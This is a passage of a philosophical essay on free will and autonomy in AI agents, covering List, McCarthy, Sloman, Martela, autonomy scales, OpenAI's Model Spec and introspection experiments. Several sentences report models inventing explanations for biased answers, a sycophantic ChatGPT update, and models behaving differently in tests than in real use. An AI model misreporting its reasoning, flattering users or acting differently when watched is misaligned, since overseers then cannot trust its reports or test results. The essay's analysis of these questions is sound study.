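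The answer depends on which part of the agent we imagine controlling. McCarthy says that if we imagine controlling a man's joints directly, he can jump over a building. If we control the nerves to his muscles, he can't do that, but he can ride a unicycle, even if he has never learned. If we control something closer to his decisions, he can't dial the president's private number, because he doesn't know it. McCarthy thinks people use several of these notions of "can", sometimes in one sentence. He adds that if we kept narrowing the notion, we would reach one on which people can do only what they actually do, and he regards that notion as superfluous.

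The broader notions are useful to a robot that learns. Suppose the new model cleans the kitchen at 80 per cent and then runs out of power in the hall, because the kitchen was dirtier than it had predicted. It can work out that it would have done better to send different signals to its wheels and go to the dock first. On AIList, David West had given much the same answer to McCarthy's challenge. He wrote that a robot is no longer in the same state after acting, because it now knows how things turned out. It can correct its predictions and choose differently next time, although its behaviour is determined throughout.

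The robot learns by considering what a different signal would have led to, and an incompatibilist can agree that this is a good way to learn. But it doesn't show that the robot's mechanism could have sent a different signal.

### List's three conditions

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher List (2025) addresses that gap more directly. He argues that an entity has free will if and only if it meets three conditions.

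- **Intentional agency.** It acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities.** It has different courses of action to choose from.
- **Causal control.** Its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

A sleepwalker who knocks over a lamp doesn't meet the conditions, but somebody who plans to break it normally does. List says we should test whether an entity meets them by asking whether we need to think of it as a chooser to explain its behaviour well. He takes this test from Daniel Dennett, but treats a successful explanation only as evidence that the entity really is a chooser, much as the success of theories of gravity is evidence that gravity exists.

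The third condition requires that the agent would not have acted without the intention, and would also have acted with it in other similar circumstances. In List's example of raising an arm to vote, his intention to vote "yes" meets both requirements. The exact state of his brain is too specific to explain the action, because he would still have raised his arm if a few brain cells had fired slightly later.

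The second condition seems hard to meet in a deterministic world. List's solution is that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the agent. At the level of circuits, the robot's exact state allows only one next step. At the level of agency, we describe the robot by its goals and its picture of its surroundings, and many exact states fit the same description. Suppose its battery is about 70 per cent full and the kitchen is dirty. The robot will dock if the exact figure is 69.9 per cent and clean if it is 70.1 per cent. Both figures fit the description, so both actions are possible at the level of agency. List argues that only possibilities at this level matter for free will.

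One might object that the rougher description merely leaves out information. A rough description of a tossed coin also allows for both heads and tails, yet the coin has no choice about how it lands. List can answer that a coin fails the first condition. He also denies that describing people as agents is a stopgap until we have a better description, because an explanation that mentioned only particles would no longer be about why people vote or keep promises.

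Clear decisions are more of a problem for List. At 20 per cent battery, every exact state that fits the description leads to docking, so the robot's state as an agent, together with its preferences, seems to leave only one possibility. List holds that agents still have a choice in such cases. He dislikes alcohol, so his friends can predict that he won't order wine in a restaurant, but he insists that he could. He argues that when we explain a choice, we assume the agent had several options and picked one. That is true, but an option in this sense is just something the agent could select if it preferred to, which is different from a future that remains possible given the agent's preferences.

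### Does a chess computer have free will?

List considers the objection that his conditions for free will are too easy to meet. A chess computer examines the legal moves and picks the one with the highest score, so it seems to be an agent that chooses between possibilities. List replies that we can equally well describe it as a device with a fixed rule that leads from each position to exactly one next position. This description doesn't mention choice and is simpler by some standards. In his view, we should credit something with free will only if describing it as a chooser explains clearly more, so neither a chess computer nor a thermostat qualifies.

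McCarthy draws the opposite conclusion about the same machine because the machine compares the consequences of its moves. He also gives a reason to doubt List's reply. With very few pieces on the board, a program can look up its move in a table, but nobody could make such a table for the whole game. In practice, the only way to state the fixed rule is to say that the computer picks the move with the highest score, which already describes it as choosing. List mentions this difficulty in a footnote but doesn't resolve it.

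Another difficulty is that an explanation that is good for one observer may be unnecessary for another. McCarthy imagines superhuman Martians who can predict a chess program's move by following its electronics. They might also predict what people do by following their brain cells, and would then not need to describe anyone as choosing. List says that a complex AI system would qualify if explanations without intentions were practically infeasible, but what is feasible depends on who is explaining. His best answer is probably the third condition. A Martian who knew the position of every particle at the vote would still miss that the arm would have gone up in thousands of slightly different brain states, provided the intention was the same.

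### One test or many?

List and Sloman agree that free will requires no mysterious power, but List keeps one test for it, while Sloman denied that one is needed. List's reason is that law, economics and everyday psychology treat people as agents who choose, and that we couldn't give up this assumption without completely changing how we explain human behaviour.

List and Sloman disagree less than they seem to, because List allows each condition to be met more or less fully, so judgments of free will may come in degrees. Sloman could add that each condition covers many designs. A toddler who always acts on the latest motive has goals, options and some control over her actions, and so does an adult who compares ten motives and rejects them all. List's test puts both in the same class, so describing how they differ would still require Sloman's distinctions.

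List's test also can't be used to tell whether an agent is self-governing, because it identifies agents that make choices, regardless of how they got their values. Beth, the philosopher whose dean had her brainwashed into loving work, has beliefs and desires, could choose to go home early, and works because she intends to, so she meets all three conditions as well as Ann does.

### What the incompatibilist can still say

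Neither McCarthy nor List has refuted Fisher's second premise, that determinism rules out free action. Incompatibilists usually support this premise with the consequence argument, which applies to the robot as follows.

1. Nobody has any choice about the distant past.
2. Nobody has any choice about the laws of nature.
3. If determinism is true, the past and the laws together guarantee that the robot docks tonight.
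4. If nobody has any choice about certain facts, or about what those facts guarantee, then nobody has any choice about the result.
5. So if determinism is true, nobody has any choice about whether the robot docks tonight, including the robot.

McCarthy and List avoid the argument in different ways. McCarthy keeps the robot's past fixed and imagines different signals reaching its wheels, but given that past, the laws governing its circuits rule those signals out. List keeps the laws and lets the exact past vary, as long as the robot's state as an agent stays the same. An incompatibilist will insist on keeping both the exact past and the laws fixed. In that sense, neither the robot nor anyone else could have done otherwise.

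List thinks a notion of freedom this demanding would be useless, since it would excuse everybody. Usefulness is a good reason for a court to adopt a definition, but it isn't evidence that people have the kind of freedom the incompatibilist is asking about. The dispute is therefore partly over which sense of "could have done otherwise" matters, and the answer may differ for autonomy and blame. If a woman leaves her job because she has thought hard about what she wants, it is hard to see how the decision would be more her own if the same thoughts could have led her to stay. But if somebody is going to make her suffer for a decision purely because she deserves it, she has a stronger case for demanding that she really could have decided otherwise.

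### Does responsibility need a line?

Some AIList contributors wanted to hold machines responsible without asking whether the machines could have done otherwise. One wrote in AIList Digest in June 1988 that if a system causes harm, we must still "blame" it, even if its state and input left it no alternative, and then try to fix it. The contributor added that jail may fix some people, while a computer needs new chips. Kort, also writing in AIList Digest, described a system that lists possible actions, evaluates them and tosses a coin to settle ties, and thought it would be reasonable to hold such a system accountable.

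Sweeney could have meant more by accountability than fixing. Suppose a man commits a murder, and a pill then removes every trace of the motives that led to it. Nothing is left to fix, but most people would think he was still accountable for the murder. McCarthy and List also separate free will from blame. McCarthy says that blame requires further structure, such as a distinction between good and bad outcomes. List says that free will is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient, because a responsible agent must also be capable of moral thinking. He thinks great apes probably have free will and largely lack the capacity for moral thinking.

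These further capacities also come in degrees, but courts sometimes need a sharp line anyway, as they do for the age at which a child can stand trial. They don't need one for other decisions, such as how to divide the cost of a collision between two drivers. A court can compare the drivers and make one pay 70 per cent and the other 30 without deciding how careful a person must be to count as a responsible driver.

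The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* notes that research on deliberation and self-control can inform such judgments. An incompatibilist can welcome that research and still hold that one condition has no degrees, because when somebody acts, either more than one future is possible or only one is. If Hadley is right, no court could find out whether a defendant had met that condition.

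## How autonomous are present-day AI agents on these accounts?

People can find out where an AI agent's aims came from, how much help it needs and, to some extent, what happens inside it, but nobody can test whether more than one future is open to it. Most of the agents that companies released in 2025 and 2026 run on a language model, a program trained on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. Other software connects the model to tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, and returns the results to the model so that it can generate the next step.

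Suppose the manager of a small theatre discovers that its website has been selling some seats twice. She asks an AI agent to fix the fault and goes home. Overnight, the agent reads the code, reproduces the error, finds that two customers can pay for the same seat at almost the same moment, and writes and tests a repair. The example is realistic, since agents now often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The agent is highly independent. It also formed goals the manager never mentioned, such as reproducing the error, but only because she wanted the website to sell each seat once.

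### Where the agent's aims come from

The manager's request explains why the agent worked on the website that night, but the agent does what people ask because of its training. A model that had only learned to predict text might continue her request with more complaints about the website. Developers therefore train it further, rewarding helpful answers and completed tasks. The resulting agent tends to carry out most requests and refuse a few, and these tendencies are its drives, as far as it has any.

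Developers may also write down which tendencies they want, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the version of 29 October 2026, which has five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. "Human agency" here means people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

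The Model Spec affects a model only through how OpenAI uses it. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Spec is mainly for people to read, and OpenAI trains and tests its models against it. Training may accidentally teach a model something that conflicts with the Spec. A model may also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. The Spec is therefore good evidence of the drives OpenAI wants its models to have, but weaker evidence of those they do have.

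The Spec also ranks instructions. OpenAI sets limits that nobody else can override, developers who build applications on the model direct it within those limits, and users direct it within the developers' limits. If the company that supplied the theatre's agent had told it never to touch a payment system, the manager could not have overruled that instruction.

OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. In its October announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI asks models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. If the theatre's agent noticed that the same fault exposed customers' addresses, it should presumably tell the manager, even though she never asked about that.

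But the agent should not take over the manager's decisions. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage according to which a model undermines human agency when it privately decides what someone "really" wants. The agent may warn the manager that she is making a mistake, but must then let her make it. It must also support attempts to correct it or shut it down.

Whether such an agent has goals of its own depends on the account. By Luck and d'Inverno's definition, it is autonomous if its tendency to carry out requests counts as a motivation, because it then has its own motive for adopting the manager's goal. If the tendency doesn't count, the agent serves her goal only as a cup serves the goal of someone drinking tea. Castelfranchi's terms describe the case better. The agent has a great deal of executive autonomy, because it chose the means, but little goal autonomy.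 Barandiaran and Almendros require self-production, so they would say that it isn't autonomous at all. A model that matched the Spec perfectly would resemble Bales's willing servants, except that the servants Bales imagined could leave.

### How much does the user have to do?

Engineers usually measure independence instead. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as how far its developers have designed it to work without a user's involvement. Its scale has five levels, each named after the user's role. The table applies the scale to the theatre.

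| Level | User's role | How the agent deals with the double bookings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The manager looks for the fault herself, and the agent suggests code when she wants it |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and she can take over any part of it |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the work but asks which kind of repair she would prefer |
| 4 | Approver | The agent selects a repair and asks only for permission to install it |
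| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and she can only read its log or switch it off |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) also uses the scale, to help decide how strictly a company should govern the agents it builds, with tighter controls at higher levels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to define and test agents, adopts the same definition of autonomy and concludes that tests of ability alone cannot measure it. Such scales go back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely.

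An agent's ability and its independence can vary separately. A very capable agent has a low level of autonomy if it has to consult its user before every step. An agent that can use only a calculator may have a high level if it works through calculations all day without supervision.

The scale doesn't measure where an agent's goals come from. Feng and colleagues illustrate all five levels with the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI, and they define a user as whoever makes the initial request. So even a level 5 agent is doing something that somebody else asked for. If the theatre's agent had a setting for its level, the manager could raise it from 2 to 5 without changing the agent's drives.

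Under the test that Feng and colleagues propose, an agent's level of autonomy also depends partly on its ability. An examiner first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it falls short of the required score, the examiner offers more help in each round until it succeeds. Suppose the required score is 80 per cent, and an agent that asks for help only when it gets stuck scores 70 alone and 85 with approvals from a user. This puts it at level 4. If the developers then install a better language model and the agent scores 85 alone, it moves up to level 5, although they haven't changed the rule about when it should ask.

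### Does Voyager have free will?

In *Artificial intelligence and free will*, Martela (2025) argues that agents built on language models already have free will in a functional sense. One of his two examples is Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, a video game about exploring, gathering materials and making tools. A language model proposes Voyager's next task, writes code to carry it out and revises the code if something goes wrong. Feng and colleagues put Voyager at their highest level of autonomy. The other example is Spitenik, an imaginary assassin drone. Martela gives it the cognitive abilities of today's unmanned aircraft, according to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*.

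He uses List's three conditions, and the test is much the same: whether an observer has to see the agent as a chooser to understand it. He told ZME Science, in *Does AI have free will?*, that we can never observe anything "from the inside", so the view from outside has to be enough. He argues that the only workable explanation of either agent is that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. Suppose Voyager needs both food and iron, and goes looking for pigs. An observer can explain this by saying that it put food first, and the explanation would still hold if the pigs had been behind a different hill. A record of every multiplication inside the language model would not explain it nearly as well.

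Martela thinks the conclusion applies broadly to current agents of this type. But The Debrief's *Does ‘Minecraft’ Have Free Will?* points out that he examined only two, Voyager and Spitenik, and Spitenik adds little evidence because it has whatever abilities its author gives it. The broader claim therefore depends on how well Voyager represents other current agents.

Voyager is a favourable case because its goals are partly readable. Its language model writes the next task in English, and that text becomes part of the input for later steps. If somebody changed "make a stone pickaxe" to "catch a fish", Voyager would try to catch a fish. This is good evidence of causal control, List's third condition, and it does not rely on Voyager's reports about itself.

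The same design limits Voyager's choice of goals. Its developers told the language model that the overall aim was to discover as many different things as possible. Voyager can choose between going after pigs and going after iron to pursue that aim, but it never had to choose between exploring and farming. Functional free will doesn't require choosing an overall aim, so Martela can be right that Voyager has it even if Voyager hardly governs itself.

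He also does not conclude that such agents are fully responsible. Like List, he thinks responsibility requires more than free will, and he compares the developer of an agent to the owner of a dog. If a dog attacks a child, people blame the dog and try to train it, but the owner still has to answer for the attack. ZME Science quotes him as saying that the developer of a drone likewise "still carries the main responsibility".

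### Waiting for a prompt

List is more cautious about present systems. He sets out what an AI system would need in order to have free will, and leaves open whether any current one has it. He would also drop the word "functional", because it might suggest that machines have a lesser kind of free will than some "physical" kind. In his view, free will exists only at the level at which we describe something as an agent.

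List's first condition, that an agent acts on beliefs and desires, is harder to check in a language model than in Voyager's list of tasks. A model may give different users different answers, which suggests that it has no stable beliefs and just produces text that fits the prompt. List replies by citing Levinstein and Herrmann, who think a model trained only to predict text might still form beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps it predict. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual units in language models that reliably encode places and dates.

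This evidence is about beliefs, and desires may be less stable. A model could represent the geography of Europe accurately and still tell one user that it would love to see Lisbon and another that travel bores it.

List also considers the objection that many AI systems act only when somebody prompts them. The philosopher Sven Nyholm concludes from this that such machines do not act on their own, and describes them as collaborating with people who start, supervise and manage their part. List answers that a system can have free will while it is making choices and be inactive the rest of the time, like a hibernating animal. Some tasks also last a long time. A military drone might watch a coastline for months and respond to threats nobody had defined in advance, and List thinks it would then be taking initiative.

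This is a good answer to the question of free will, since a doctor who works only when an agency telephones still chooses how to treat her patients. But the comparison with hibernation is less helpful for self-government, because a bear wakes with its own drives to eat and find a mate, while the theatre's agent gets its goals from whatever the next person wants.

One way to find out whether such agents have other drives is to give them nothing to do. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) reports that agents spontaneously show signs of metacognition, or thinking about their own thinking. This may not be a drive, however. Somebody still has to start the program and keep prompting it for the next step, and language models learn from fiction in which machines often wonder about their own nature. An agent might write about its own mind because it is curious, or because it is imitating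 those stories.

### Several motives, or one?

Sloman's distinctions concern how an agent's motives work, and a language model's reports about its own motives can be misleading. *Latent Introspection* (2026) cites research from 2023 in which irrelevant features of a prompt influenced models' answers, and the models made up explanations for those answers. For example, if the answer to every example in a prompt is A, a model may also answer A to the next question, then give a reason unrelated to the pattern. An agent's report that it weighed two motives may be just as unreliable. The tasks Voyager writes are better evidence, because they help cause what it does next.

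Sloman distinguishes agents with a single top-level goal from agents with several independent sources of motivation. The five values in the Model Spec look like several sources, and Mowshowitz notes that they frequently conflict, but a model need not have a separate mechanism for each value.

A model's behaviour is better evidence. If it refuses to help a user make a bomb, something other than the user's request must be affecting what it does. OpenAI also reports that following instructions, keeping to safety limits and expressing uncertainty often require different training techniques and go wrong in different ways. If a single drive produced all three, we would expect them to go wrong together more often.

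Still, training might have produced a single tendency, to do whatever would have earned a high score, which could look like several tendencies on familiar requests. Researchers could try to test this by weakening a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests and checking whether its honesty weakened too.

### Does the agent weigh its motives?

Under the Spec, the model usually resolves conflicts between instructions by their rank. A user who asks for a comic insult can override the default rule against abuse, but no user can override the rule about bombs. In Sloman's terms, this is a motive comparator that uses qualitative rules. Side effects require more judgment, because the Spec only lists considerations to balance, such as whether the model can undo an action and whether the action is proportionate to the task.

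In March 2026 OpenAI published a small set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Spec's statements as possible. Newer models complied more than older ones, and OpenAI attributes only a small part of the improvement to judging older models by newer rules. These results suggest that models increasingly settle conflicts as OpenAI intends. They don't show that the models weigh one consideration against another, because a model could have learned which response goes with which type of scenario.

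Easy cases are especially uninformative. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have overdetermined answers, meaning that more than one consideration would be enough to settle them. A model could get all of these right by looking at only one consideration.

A better test would vary one thing at a time. Suppose the theatre's agent could finish its repair sooner by deleting old bookings. If it deletes ten but refuses to delete ten thousand, then agrees once there is a backup, its choice depends on how much the theatre could lose. That would be fairly good evidence that the agent weighs the possible loss against finishing sooner, whatever it wrote about its reasons.

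### What does experience change?

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) distinguishes three ways an agent can adapt. It can respond to context, update the function that maps situations to actions, or reflect on how to update that function. The theatre's agent responds to context all night, as each test result affects what it tries next. If it keeps notes, it may also remember next month that the manager dislikes changes on the day of a performance. It would then have learned something about her, but its tendency to do what she wants would be unchanged. Voyager similarly saves programs that worked and reuses them, so experience improves its methods without changing its overall aim.

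Training can change a model's drives, but developers decide when to train it and what to reward, and every copy of the model then starts with the same drives. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) gives a reason why this matters. It argues that an agent's actions must relate to its "accessible history", meaning what it has learned and achieved as an individual. A cat that has developed a habit of pushing mugs off tables has such a history. According to the paper, a single-celled organism does not act from one, because its reaction to light depends on what kind of organism it is. The paper concluded in 2024 that language models were not yet agents, and suggested that developers might create an artificial agent by combining existing designs.

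Many agents now have a memory, which gives them something like an accessible history. If two copies of one model worked for a year at different theatres, one under a cautious manager and the other under a reckless one, they might then handle the same new task differently because their notes differed. If someone deleted the notes, the copies would probably act alike again. This might suggest that experience changed only the notes, not the agents' motives.

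List gives a reason to resist that conclusion. He holds that free will belongs to an AI system as a whole, not to the computer that runs it. If the notes are part of the system, deleting them is more like erasing a person's memories than taking away her diary, and losing her memories might well change what she wants. So how much experience can change an agent depends partly on what we count as part of the agent.

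### Can a model inspect its own states?

Sloman also distinguished agents that can examine their own motive generators from agents that can't. A language model's own answer is weak evidence that it can do this, because it has learned from many descriptions of people examining themselves and may be imitating them. In 2025 Lindsey, at the AI company Anthropic, avoided this problem by changing a model's internal state and checking whether the model noticed.

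*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the experiment. The researchers told the model that they might inject a "thought" into its activations, the numbers that represent what it is processing. In some trials they added the pattern of activity for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and in control trials they added nothing. The model sometimes reported an injected thought immediately and then named the concept correctly. The speed matters because a model that had already begun to write about capital letters could have guessed the concept from its own words.

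Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected injections about 20 per cent of the time with almost no false alarms, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). In 100 trials with an injection and 100 without, a model would report about 20 injections, nearly all correctly. It would report nothing in the other 180 trials, although about 80 of them contained an injection. So a positive report in this experiment is very reliable, but researchers can infer little from the lack of one.

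Even a correct report may include invented details. Opus 4.1 described the injected capital letters as "overly intense", and the researchers warn that the prompt may have suggested this description.

A model may also detect more than it reports. *Latent Introspection* repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download, and examined the probabilities they gave to possible next words as well as the words they produced. By default, the models' text denied that anything had happened, but the probabilities contained up to 1.66 bits of information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. That is about half the 3.17 bits (log₂ 9) needed to identify the concept with certainty, and roughly enough to narrow nine possibilities down to three. The signal was weaker in the models' final layers.

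Further training can greatly improve the reports. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites Rivera and Africa, who gave models a little extra training in detecting injections. Their models then detected up to 95.5 per cent of injections and identified 71.2 per cent of the concepts, without false alarms, even though the training had not included those concepts. The models may already have had this ability but seldom used it, or the training may have given it to them.

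Researchers disagree about what the models detect. *Latent Introspection* mentions work in which models could not reliably tell a change to their internal state from a matching change to the text they were reading. They may therefore detect that something is unusual without detecting that it is internal.

Sloman's distinction also requires more than these experiments test. The idea of capital letters is not a motive, and a model might detect it perfectly without any access to what makes the model helpful or cautious. A more relevant experiment would secretly strengthen one of the model's tendencies, as the operator strengthened the rover's sampling drive, and test whether the model detected the change in its motives. Sloman also had in mind agents that could analyse and change their motive generators. A model that reports an injected thought has detected interference, which Professor Plum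 never does when neuroscientists press their button, but it has not changed anything.

### Regard for others

Sloman's distinction between selfish and sympathetic agents does not fit language-model agents very well, because it is unclear whether they have any well-being of their own to put first. They could still differ in whether they care about other people or only tend to please the person they are talking to.

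The Model Spec calls for concern. Newsroom America explains that "care" includes attending to the circumstances of everyone affected, and that minimising harm includes considering an action's foreseeable consequences. But kind words are poor evidence that a model has this concern. Aalto University recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT in 2025 because it was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. A model like that might praise a man's plan to put his savings into a failing restaurant, and he would probably find it considerate even though it ignored the risk to his savings.

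Researchers would learn more from cases where the user wants something that is bad for someone else. Suppose the theatre's manager asks the agent to delete the record of the double bookings so that she doesn't have to refund anyone. An agent that only wants to please her will delete the record. An agent that refuses may be concerned about the customers, or may just have learned a rule against hiding evidence. Researchers could distinguish these by testing what the agent does when no rule applies, for example whether it mentions that a customer in a wheelchair has lost the only seat she can use.

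OpenAI's latest changes affect what such tests can show. Mowshowitz reports that the company removed a section telling models to love humanity, which it classed as style guidance, and objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style. He also quotes a new rule that models should treat the side effects of their actions as real, even if the task seems to be a simulation or test, unless someone explicitly says otherwise. If a model follows that rule, its good behaviour in a test is better evidence of how it will treat real customers. That behaviour does not necessarily show that the model cares about them, because it might be following the rule for its own sake.
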